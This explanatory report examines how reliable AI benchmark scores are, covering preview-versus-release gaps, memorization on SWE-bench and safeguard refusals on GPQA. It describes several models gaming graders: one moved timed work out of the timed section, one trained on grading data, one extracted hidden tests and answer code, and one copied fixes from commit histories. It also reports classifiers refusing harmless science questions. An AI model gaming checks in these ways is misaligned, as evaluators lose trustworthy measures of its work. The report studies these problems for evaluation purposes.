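An automatic grader checks something simpler than what the test's designers care about, such as whether a set of tests passes or a timer shows a low number. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing these checks, so it can teach the model to pass them without doing the work.

Anthropic found two new tricks of this kind when it tested Mythos Preview on AI research tasks. When asked to make a training program run faster, the model moved the work to a part of the program that was not timed. In a forecasting task, it found the data that would be used to grade its predictions and trained its forecasting model on that data.

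Anthropic says it checks every transcript from these tests for problems that could affect the score. It excluded the affected runs, and staff inspected every run that produced a maximum score. That inspection matters because some of these tasks report a model's highest score, so one unnoticed trick could set the result. If the checks caught everything, these tricks contributed nothing to Mythos Preview's published lead over Opus 4.6 on those tasks.

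Removing such runs is easy when they are rare, but METR (2026) had a much harder problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In some attempts, Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it recovered hidden source code that described the expected answer.

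The three estimates of Sol's time horizon mentioned earlier have very wide confidence intervals:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as a failure measures how often the model completed the work as asked, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have managed without it. Counting it as a success measures how often the model got past the checker. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which helps explain why the interval is so wide. Discarding can also inflate the score of a model that cheats mainly on tasks it can't do, because those tasks are then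 left out of its score.

Sol's lead over an older model could depend heavily on the choice of rule. Against a model that never cheats and has a time horizon of 10 hours, Sol would be ahead by 1.3 hours under the first rule and by more than 260 hours under the last. METR trusted none of the three figures, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI. It concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of the best existing models.

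METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats. Two testers using the same rule could therefore get different scores for the same model if one stated more clearly what was forbidden.

### Learning the quirks of flawed items

Some benchmark items have the wrong reference answer. In the earlier example of a key with 6 wrong answers out of 100, a model that answers the other 94 correctly scores 100 instead of 94 if it has learned to give those wrong answers. Developers can teach a model such errors without leaking the test, for instance by training it on other material from the same source that has the same mistakes and conventions. This possibility also makes very high scores on SWE-bench Verified harder to interpret, because that benchmark contains faulty problems.

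Testers can detect the habit cleanly in speech recognition because they can compare a model's output with the recording as well as with the reference transcript. The usual measure, word error rate, counts the words a model gets wrong relative to that transcript. If the transcript contains a mistake, a model that writes down exactly what the speaker said gets an error.

*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) looks for places where models agree with the reference transcript and not with the audio. One probe masks numbers in the audio. When the rest of the sentence doesn't reveal the number, matching the transcript far more often than chance suggests that a model has learned something about the benchmark. Other probes look at mistakes in the transcripts and at changes between spelling conventions.

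The researchers found this behavior in many of the highest-scoring models on two public benchmarks. The models shifted toward the benchmark's version of the text when a clip contained enough acoustic cues typical of the benchmark. The same model might therefore transcribe an ordinary recording faithfully and still have an inflated benchmark score. A competitor that transcribed the audio more accurately would lose points wherever the benchmark's transcript was wrong, and could rank lower as a result.

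## Have released models matched the scores of their unreleased versions?

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can check its published scores by running the tests. OpenAI's released o3 scored lower than the version that OpenAI showed in December 2024, now known as o3-preview. On a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, the preview scored 76 and 88 percent, while the o3 released four months later scored 41 and 53 percent. But within a year of the preview, the public could use a model that beat all of these scores.

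### o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the ARC-AGI series as a measure of how well a system generalizes from a few examples to unfamiliar tasks. Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, with GPT-3 scoring zero in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5 percent in 2024.

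OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and at first offered it only to researchers who would help test its safety. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7 percent on 100 semi-private tasks with 6 attempts at each task, and 87.5 percent with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much computation. Based on the published token counts, both runs used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra computation went to more attempts rather than longer reasoning. At the prices OpenAI later charged for o3-pro, the smaller run cost $26 per task and the larger one $4,560, compared with the roughly $5 per task that ARC Prize had paid people.

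OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41 percent at low reasoning effort and 53 percent at medium. At medium effort, the model returned answers for 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Even if o3 had solved all seven, it would have scored only 60 percent.

The model has no usable score at high effort, the setting most like the preview's large budget. It returned answers for 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82 percent of those right. ARC Prize found that the tasks it answered first tended to be easier, so 82 percent is too high an estimate for the full set. Counting every missing answer as wrong gives about 30 percent, which is probably too low.

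The preview scored 76 percent at "low" and 88 percent at "high," while the released model scored 41 percent at "low" and 53 percent at "medium." The labels aren't equivalent, because the preview's refer to the number of attempts and the released model's refer to how long it reasons. The closest available comparison is between the preview's smaller run, "low," and the released model at medium effort. The released model scored 22.7 points lower, a gap more than three times its standard error and so unlikely to be luck.

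By a rough measure, the released o3 kept half of the preview's lead over earlier models. ARC Prize notes that typical models that reason in a single chain of thought scored around 30 percent. The preview's smaller run scored about 46 points above that level, and the released o3 scored 23 points above it.

### What changed before the release

OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It could process images as well as text, had less test-time compute available, and was tuned for chat and other products. Unlike the preview, it was not trained directly on ARC tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that the released model was smaller and had a different architecture.

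Any of these changes could have lowered the score, and the published results can't show how much each one contributed. Extra attempts raised the preview's score by 11.8 points, using 172 times the computation, but the released model might gain a different amount. Outsiders could measure that gain by running the released o3 many times on each task. To measure the effect of ARC training, they would need a copy of the preview without that training, which only OpenAI could supply. ARC Prize said that it had not tested such a copy.

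The effect of the training could be large. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, differences in practice with the test task accounted for most of a 19-point advantage on GSM8K. The effect may also depend on the compute budget, because a model that has practised on ARC tasks may produce more correct answers among its 1,024 attempts.

ARC Prize's two reports differ on how much ARC data the preview was trained on. The December report says that OpenAI used 75 percent of the public training set, which has 400 practice tasks. The April report says 75 percent of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", and The Decoder repeats this. The full dataset also includes evaluation tasks, so the April wording would mean that OpenAI had trained the preview on at least 200 evaluation tasks.

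The December wording is probably correct, because it is more specific and ARC Prize left it in place when it revised the page a year later. The scores also weakly support it. With 6 attempts, the preview scored 7 points higher on the 400 public evaluation tasks than on the semi-private ones, and with 1,024 attempts it scored 4 points higher. Both differences are small enough to be chance, and training on many of the public evaluation tasks would probably have produced a larger one. If the December wording is right, the preview was trained on other puzzles in the same format but not on the ones used for its reported score.

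### The FrontierMath score

OpenAI also claimed in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath. Mark Chen, a research executive at OpenAI, said that every other available model scored below 2 percent. On April 18, 2025, Epoch AI, which created the test, published its own result of about 10 percent for the released o3.

Epoch offered several possible reasons. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more test-time compute, and Chen had said that the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". The problems may also have differed, since Epoch used 290 from a February 2025 version of the test, while OpenAI may have used 180 from a November 2024 version.

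The change in problems probably can't explain the whole drop. A score of 25 percent on 180 problems means o3 solved 45. If the newer set contained all 180 and o3 had solved the same 45 but none of the additional 110, its score would still have been 15.5 percent.

Compute may explain more of the gap. OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that was in line with what Epoch later found, according to BusinessGhana. If that score came from a smaller compute budget, the preview and the released model may have been about equally good at these problems under ordinary conditions. But the model had also changed. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had made the released version more cost-efficient and more useful in general, Candid.Technology reports.

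The December score was a poor guide for customers choosing a model. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that two smaller OpenAI models scored higher than o3 in Epoch's test. The better of them scored between 15 and 19 percent.

A separate dispute concerned OpenAI's access to the test. Fortune (2025) called it "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

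OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, according to The Decoder. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have.

Access to the answers doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them. A model that had memorized most of the solutions should have scored far above 25 percent. But a developer can benefit from the answers without training on them, for instance by tuning its prompts and harness on the same problems. The 25 percent score is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on problems OpenAI had never seen.

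### Later models passed both scores

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, just under a year after the preview. ARC Prize verified that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per task, according to a note quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. ARC Prize put the cost of the preview's 88 percent score at about $4,500 per task, so the newer model scored slightly higher at roughly 1/390 of the cost. On FrontierMath, VentureBeat reports scores of 40.3 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 31.0 percent for its predecessor, both above the 25 percent claimed for o3.

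| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview (unreleased) | 75.7% and 87.5% | over 25% |
| April 2025 | o3 | 41% and 53% | about 10% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 90.5% (Pro) | 40.3% (Thinking, Tiers 1–3) |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | not listed |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | not listed | 98% (Tier 4 only) |

ARC Prize verified the Opus 5 score, while the Astra score is OpenAI's own figure. The FrontierMath column is not a consistent series. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the test's faulty problems were corrected only in June 2026, after all the earlier scores in the column.

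The preview showed what OpenAI's public models could do about a year later, but not what customers would get when they bought o3.

However, high scores on ARC-AGI-1 don't require a broadly capable model. By December 2024, a large combination of inexpensive programs from ARC Prize's public competition could score 81 percent on another private set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Results on the harder ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, are better evidence that the later gains were real. The released o3 scored below 3 percent on that test, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 percent and Opus 5 scored 90.4 percent.

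### Llama 4 Maverick's two versions

The released o3 came four months after o3-preview, but in April 2025 Meta promoted the ranking of one version of Llama 4 Maverick while releasing another. The promoted version ranked second on LMArena's Chatbot Arena. Meta acknowledged that it was an "experimental chat version", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). By April 12, the released version had been ranked separately, in 32nd place.

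LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons with other models. The experimental version's answers tended to be longer and more heavily formatted, and often used emoticons. LMArena said Meta had customized it to appeal to human voters and should have made that clearer. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta did not say that the ranking belonged to a different model from the one people could download.

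The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal scores. Length and formatting may not explain the whole gap between the two versions, since the experimental one dropped only from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for such features. The adjustment may have missed other things voters liked, such as a friendlier tone, or the two versions may have differed in substance.

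A released model can also fall short of expectations partly because outsiders have not yet learned how to run or mark it properly. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed Llama 4's uneven quality on services that had not finished setting up the models, and he denied that Meta had trained on test sets. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had been rejecting answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began accepting them, Maverick rose only from 49 to 50 on its index, but the smaller Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43.

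### Claude Fable 5's safeguards

Safeguards can also lower a released model's score. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5, which it did not release publicly, and Claude Fable 5, the public version with safeguards. Anthropic says the two have the same capabilities, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In principle, this is a much cleaner comparison than the one between o3-preview and o3. But outsiders could not test Mythos 5, so they could not measure the difference directly.

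Another article from the company, *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, describes the company's tests of Fable 5. Separate programs called classifiers screened every prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered any prompt they flagged. Developers who connected to the model directly received a refusal unless they had chosen to send flagged prompts to Opus 4.8. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch only in a separate log, so a tester who didn't check it could mistake Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's.

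Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond depended heavily on how flagged questions were handled. Vals AI, an independent tester, reported 93.18 percent (ranked second) when Opus 4.8 answered them and 55.56 percent (ranked 94th) when every refusal counted as a failure.

Together, the two figures put limits on Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered. If both come from the same set of answers, Fable 5 got 55.56 percent of the questions right by itself, and Opus 4.8 got another 37.62 percent right. The classifiers must therefore have stopped between 37.62 and 44.44 percent of the questions. Fable 5 was right on between 89 and 100 percent of those it answered, so its low score came mostly from refusals rather than a lack of scientific knowledge.

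This matters when a later unreleased model is compared with Fable 5. A model that scored 95 percent with its safeguards off would lead Fable 5 by 39 points on one measure and by 2 on the other. The 39-point lead is relevant to a biologist whose questions Fable 5 refuses, but it is a poor measure of progress in what Anthropic's models know.

The effect is small on tests that rarely trigger the classifiers. On the Vals Index, which combines several tests, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed without help, compared with 15.8 percent for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks where Opus 4.8 had taken over.

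ARC Prize published no verified score for Fable 5 at the time because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and ARC Prize declined to expose its private tasks. Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers at any time, which would change the scores even if the model stayed the same. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 later addressed the frequent refusals of harmless science questions.

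### Scores that held up

These cases attracted attention because their scores didn't match. To see how common such mismatches are, Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its reported GPQA Diamond score with the score from Epoch's own test.

| Model | Reported | Epoch's result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
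| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences between the reported scores and Epoch's is statistically significant, and the reported scores are only 0.7 points higher on average. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed.

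Epoch's method could easily miss a small exaggeration. Its standard errors are between 2 and 3.2 points, so a reported score would have to be about 4 to 6 points too high to differ significantly from Epoch's. Both sides used the same questions, so a paired comparison might have found some of the smaller differences significant. But a discrepancy as large as the 15-point one on FrontierMath would have been obvious.

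The comparison covers only models that Epoch could run itself, on a single multiple-choice test, which is less sensitive to test conditions than long tasks are. It is good evidence that developers usually report this kind of score accurately for models they release, but it can't show whether an unreleased model will change before release. For example, Maverick's reported GPQA score was within 3 points of Epoch's result, even though Meta had promoted a different version on the Arena from the one it released.

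## Did memorization explain Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6?

Memorization may explain part of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6, especially on SWE-bench Verified, but it is unlikely to explain the whole lead across many tests. SWE-bench problems come from public software projects. The model gets a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the project's code from before the fix. It then writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, which hidden tests check. The project's own fix, called the gold patch, is public, so a model may have seen it in training.

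The table gives scores from the system card that Anthropic published in April 2026.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 59.0% | 27.1% | 31.9 |
| CharXiv Reasoning (no tools) | 86.1% | 61.5% | 24.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (no tools) | 56.8% | 40.0% | 16.8 |
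| GraphWalks (long prompts) | 80.0% | 38.7% | 41.3 |
| OSWorld | 79.6% | 72.7% | 6.9 |

SWE-bench Multilingual covers nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Multimodal adds screenshots and design mockups. CharXiv contains questions about charts from scientific papers, and GraphWalks contains questions about networks of links listed in a very long prompt. In OSWorld, the model operates a desktop computer.

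### Anthropic's filter

Anthropic tries to remove test material from its training data, but it still found signs of memorization on SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. On one problem, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the benchmark's reference solution and reproduced its helper functions exactly.

To see how much memorization mattered, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that the solution was memorized. The model looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches would have worked, or the same distinctive comments. Anthropic instructed it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also checked for long stretches of identical comments.

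Anthropic dropped a problem for all the compared models if either check flagged any model's attempt at it, then recalculated the scores. It repeated this at every cutoff from 0 to 1. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead throughout, although the results became erratic once fewer than about 30 problems remained.

At a cutoff of 0.7, the filter removed 8 to 15 percent of each test, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On Verified, its lead on the remaining problems was therefore at least 9.6 points. Those problems made up at least 85 percent of the test, so they contributed at least 0.85 × 9.6, or 8.2 points, to the original 13.1-point lead. The removed problems contributed at most about 5 points. The same calculation for Pro gives at most about 7 of 24.4 points.

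Some of those points may reflect skill, because the flagged problems could be harder. But as Anthropic relaxed the filter and flagged problems returned, Opus 4.6's score fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic acknowledges that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some difficult problems that the older models couldn't solve. The evidence supports the card's first conclusion, that memorization is "not a primary explanation" for the improvement, better than its second, that memorization does not explain the improvement.

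### Dupree's simulation

K. Matthew Dupree argued that if the detector makes mistakes, a lead made up entirely of memorized answers could pass Anthropic's check. *How good is Mythos?* cites his argument as a reason to doubt the company's conclusion. Dupree's code, posted by kmdupr33, in *anthropic-error*, simulates the check in three steps:

1. A simulated Opus 4.6 has an 80 percent chance of solving each of 500 problems. Every problem gets a random memorization score between 0.05 and 0.9, whether or not the model solves it.
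2. A simulated Mythos Preview starts with the same results. Each problem that Opus 4.6 failed then has a 50 percent chance of becoming a success through memorization. The memorization score for that problem rises by a random amount between 0.1 and 0.65, up to a maximum of 0.9.
3. The program removes problems with scores above a cutoff and recalculates each model's pass rate.

On average, Opus 4.6 solves 400 problems and Mythos Preview solves 450. All 50 extra successes come from memory. The detector is unreliable because some memorized answers get lower scores than answers the model worked out. As the cutoff falls, Mythos Preview's lead hardly changes.

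However, the program filters each model by its own memorization scores, whereas Anthropic removed each flagged problem for every model. This difference produces most of the result. If a perfect detector removed all 50 memorized problems from Mythos Preview's record only, Mythos Preview would have 400 successes on 450 problems, or 88.9 percent. Opus 4.6 would still have 400 successes on 500 problems, or 80 percent, because its failures on those 50 problems would still count. Mythos Preview would therefore lead by 8.9 points even though the detector had caught every memorized problem.

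The next table shows the average lead in Dupree's simulation under his filter and under Anthropic's.

| Cutoff | Lead with separate filters | Lead with a shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (all problems) | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.7 | 9.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 9.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.3 | 9.0 points | 0.9 points |

Applying the same filter to both models shrinks the simulated lead toward zero. Mythos Preview's actual lead over Opus 4.6 did not shrink this way, so the simulation doesn't show that Anthropic's check would miss a lead of this kind that came from memorization.

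A worse detector could still miss one. Suppose Mythos Preview solved everything that Opus 4.6 solved, and had memorized all the additional problems it solved. Let m be the share of those memorized problems that the filter misses, and q the share of all problems that it removes. Then

lead after filtering = lead before filtering × m/(1 − q)

On Verified, the lead fell from 13.1 points to no less than 9.6 after filtering. For memorization to explain the lead, the filter must have missed at least 62 percent of the memorized problems, even if it removed 15 percent of all problems. On Pro, it must have missed at least 73 percent. These are high failure rates for a cutoff that Anthropic chose to catch as many cases as possible.

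Mythos Preview would also need to have memorized many more solutions than Opus 4.6, even though both models came from the same company and the problems were public. That is possible, since larger models can retain more of their training data, but Dupree's simulation assumes it and so isn't evidence for it.

### Memory without copied code

A detector that compares finished patches can miss other kinds of memorization, such as when a model remembers which file contained a bug but writes its own fix. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a finding by Liang and colleagues that models recalled file paths up to 76 percent of the time, compared with up to 53 percent for files from outside the benchmark.

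*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this familiarity helps. The researchers disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified by consistently renaming files and functions, reordering code, rewriting the code near the bug and rewording the problem description. The software still behaved the same way and had the same bug.

The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. In the three models for which the researchers tested each change separately, renaming lowered scores the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points. The two models whose actions they analyzed in detail spent more than 80 percent of their extra steps exploring the project.

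The disguise might also have made the problems harder. To check, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 problems that were newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.3 percent) both with and without the disguise. But if its score had fallen in the same proportion as on Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer, a change that could easily go unnoticed in a sample this small.

In one comparison, disguising familiar names lowered the weaker model's score more. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 72.8 to 66.8 percent, while GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8 to 35.6 percent, so DeepSeek's lead grew from 26.0 to 31.2 points. Chen and colleagues did not test any Claude models, so the same change could have widened or narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6.

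### Passing the flawed problems

The strongest reason to suspect memorization on SWE-bench Verified comes from flaws in the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or about 82 problems:

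- About 49 had tests that required particular details the description did not mention.
- About 26 had tests for additional features that the description did not mention.
- About 7 had other faults.

A model that solved every problem except the 82 flawed ones would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6 percent. *How good is Mythos?* suggests that this may be the highest score a model can fairly achieve without memorization, cheating or luck. Mythos Preview averaged 93.9 percent, or 469.5 problems, so it must have passed at least 51 of the flawed problems on average.

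How much this contributed to Mythos Preview's lead depends on how many flawed problems Opus 4.6 passed. Opus 4.6 solved 404 problems, possibly without passing any flawed ones. In that case, at least 51 of the roughly 65 problems in Mythos Preview's lead were flawed, and its lead on the sound problems was at most 14 problems, or 3.3 points. If Opus 4.6 passed 31 flawed problems, Mythos Preview's lead on the sound ones could be as large as 45 problems, or 10.8 points. Anthropic's card gives only the totals, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer.

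A model can sometimes pass a flawed problem without having memorized the solution, by guessing what the tests require. In one problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests require a new function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions. The same file has a function called `get_visibility`, so a model that follows the project's naming style might choose the right name.

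OpenAI described the flawed problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model might still guess some of them correctly. Its selection rule also included problems that o3 had solved in some of its 64 runs. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, explains that studying nearby code and a project's conventions can often resolve a reasonable ambiguity. A model that does this well has a useful skill, even if the benchmark's designers didn't intend to test it.

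But guessing names can't explain all of Mythos Preview's successes on flawed problems. Even if it passed all 49 problems whose tests required unstated details, it must also have passed at least two or three of the other flawed problems, some of which require much more than guessing a name. For example, one problem from SymPy, a mathematics program, describes a single bug, but its tests also check fixes for two other bugs.

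There is also direct evidence that models have memorized some solutions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems its auditors considered almost impossible. For one problem, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled which software version had introduced it. In separate tests, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced from memory the code and comment that an Astropy fix had removed. Anthropic's detector might miss cases where a model remembered only a required name and wrote the rest itself.

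But this evidence also suggests that earlier models, perhaps including Opus 4.6, had some of the same advantage. Claude Opus 4.8 also passed flawed problems. Anthropic reported in June that it scored 88.6 percent, which means it passed at least 25 of them.

### The evidence on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro was meant to reduce the risk of memorization. Its public problems come from projects whose licenses make their code less likely to appear in training data. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended the benchmark after finding that contamination was much rarer than in SWE-bench Verified and that no model could reproduce a complete gold patch.

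Anthropic's own chart seems to show more memorization on Pro than on Verified. *How good is Mythos?* reports median memorization probabilities of 42 percent for Pro and 35 percent for Verified, measured from the chart. It concludes that either Mythos Preview's training data contained more Pro solutions than expected or Anthropic's estimates were unreliable.

The wording of the problems may also have raised the estimates. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 problems, notes that the descriptions include requirements taken from the gold patch, often in more detail than the tests need. A model that follows these requirements will write code more like the gold patch. Anthropic told its detector to disregard such similarity, but the detector may not have done so perfectly.

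The chart also conflicts with the headline result for Mythos Preview on Pro. With no problems removed, the two scores should match, but the chart shows 84.8 percent instead of 77.8. *How good is Mythos?* credits a Reddit user with spotting the mismatch and found no similarly large one on the other tests. Anthropic repeated the 77.8 percent figure in June, so that is probably the correct score. But the mismatch makes the filter's results for Pro less trustworthy, including the estimate that flagged problems contributed at most 7 points.

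Flawed problems are common in Pro too. In OpenAI's later audit, automated agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken problems out of 731, and human reviewers found 249, so OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Some of these problems are too easy to pass because their tests don't fully check the requested feature. The human reviewers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's problems, and the agents in 4.1 percent.

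Excluding those problems leaves about 170 to 180 that could reject a correct solution. Mythos Preview scored 77.8 percent, so it passed at least 8 to 18 of these, far fewer than the minimum of 51 on Verified. The flawed-problem argument is therefore much weaker for Pro, although the lenient tests may have given either model credit for incomplete work.

A model can also copy an answer without having memorized it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) describes a study in which Cursor, the maker of an AI programming tool, found that Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63 percent of its successful solutions. When Cursor blocked the commit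 history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent.

Anthropic's June score for Opus 4.8 on Pro was 69.2 percent, closer to Cursor's restricted result than to its unrestricted one. This may be because Anthropic's setup gave models fewer chances to look up answers, but the harnesses could differ in other ways. Anthropic also became slightly more cautious about the benchmark. In April it said Pro had "no public ground-truth leakage", and in June it changed "no" to "reduced".

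Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5 may also be specific to SWE-bench. The two models are nearly tied on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 82.0 and 82.7 percent, but Mythos Preview leads by 19.2 points on SWE-bench Pro. Memorization could explain this pattern, but so could a real strength in repairing large software projects.

FrontierCode, a newer benchmark from the AI company Cognition, somewhat supports the second explanation. Its 150 tasks also involve changes to open-source projects and were written by the projects' maintainers. Anthropic lists no score for Mythos Preview, but Claude Fable 5, which performs about as well on SWE-bench Pro, scored 46.3 percent on the main set. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 25.5 percent, so the Claude models' advantage over GPT-5.5 extends beyond SWE-bench. The evidence about Mythos Preview is indirect, and some of the original code may have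 been in the models' training data.

### Altered questions and private tests

Anthropic tested for memorization more directly on CharXiv. Memorization was a serious concern there because Anthropic had found most of the benchmark's questions and answers in its training data. Staff rewrote 100 items, changing the question or chart so that the correct answer was different but the difficulty was about the same. If Mythos Preview had relied on remembered answers, its score should have fallen on the rewritten items.

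Mythos Preview's score rose from 83.2 to 85.1 percent on the rewritten items, according to *Section 6*, a set of notes on the system card. With 100 items, chance could hide a drop of up to about 8 points, much less than the model's 24.6-point lead over Opus 4.6. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview only with models from Google and OpenAI in this experiment, so it doesn't show how Opus 4.6 would have done on the rewritten items.

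MMMU-Pro combines images with academic questions, and Anthropic found many of the images in its training data. Anthropic could not easily write equivalent new questions for most of the test, so it left the score out of the card.

Mythos Preview also outscored Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, a test of how well models exploit weaknesses in real software, by 83.1 percent to 66.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. This shows that the improvement wasn't limited to SWE-bench. But information about some of those weaknesses may also be public, so the test doesn't rule out memorization.

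UK AISI's cyber ranges are better protected against memorization because they are private. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which would take an expert more than 10 hours according to Anthropic's card. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6 never finished, though its best attempt reached step 28.

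Memorizing a public answer can't explain success on a private network. But there were few attempts, and two equally good models would split three successes to none about 21 percent of the time. The results on this range are therefore better evidence that Mythos Preview has real skill than that it is far ahead of Opus 4.6. No model had succeeded on a harder range called Cooling Tower.

Mythos Preview has a smaller advantage over released models on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. It scored 86.9 percent in April, compared with 90.1 percent for GPT-5.5 Pro. In June, Anthropic reported 87.9 percent for Mythos Preview and 84.3 percent for Opus 4.8 working as a single agent. But GPT-5.5 Pro and Opus 4.8 are both newer than Opus 4.6, so these scores are weak evidence about Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6.

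Two other results are harder to explain by memorization. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by 55 points on USAMO problems from a 2026 competition, whose solutions had less time to spread online. It also led by 41 points on GraphWalks, which requires following links through a long list. Remembering general facts or familiar code would help little with that task.

Anthropic also says that Mythos Preview improved on internal tests that aren't in any training data. These could be the best evidence against memorization, but the card gives no scores for them in this argument. Outsiders therefore can't check how large the gains were or whether they matched those on SWE-bench.

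### How secure the lead is on each test

Copied patches probably account for less than half of Mythos Preview's 13.1-point lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. But because Mythos Preview passed at least 51 flawed problems, nobody can tell from the published scores how much of the lead comes from better programming.

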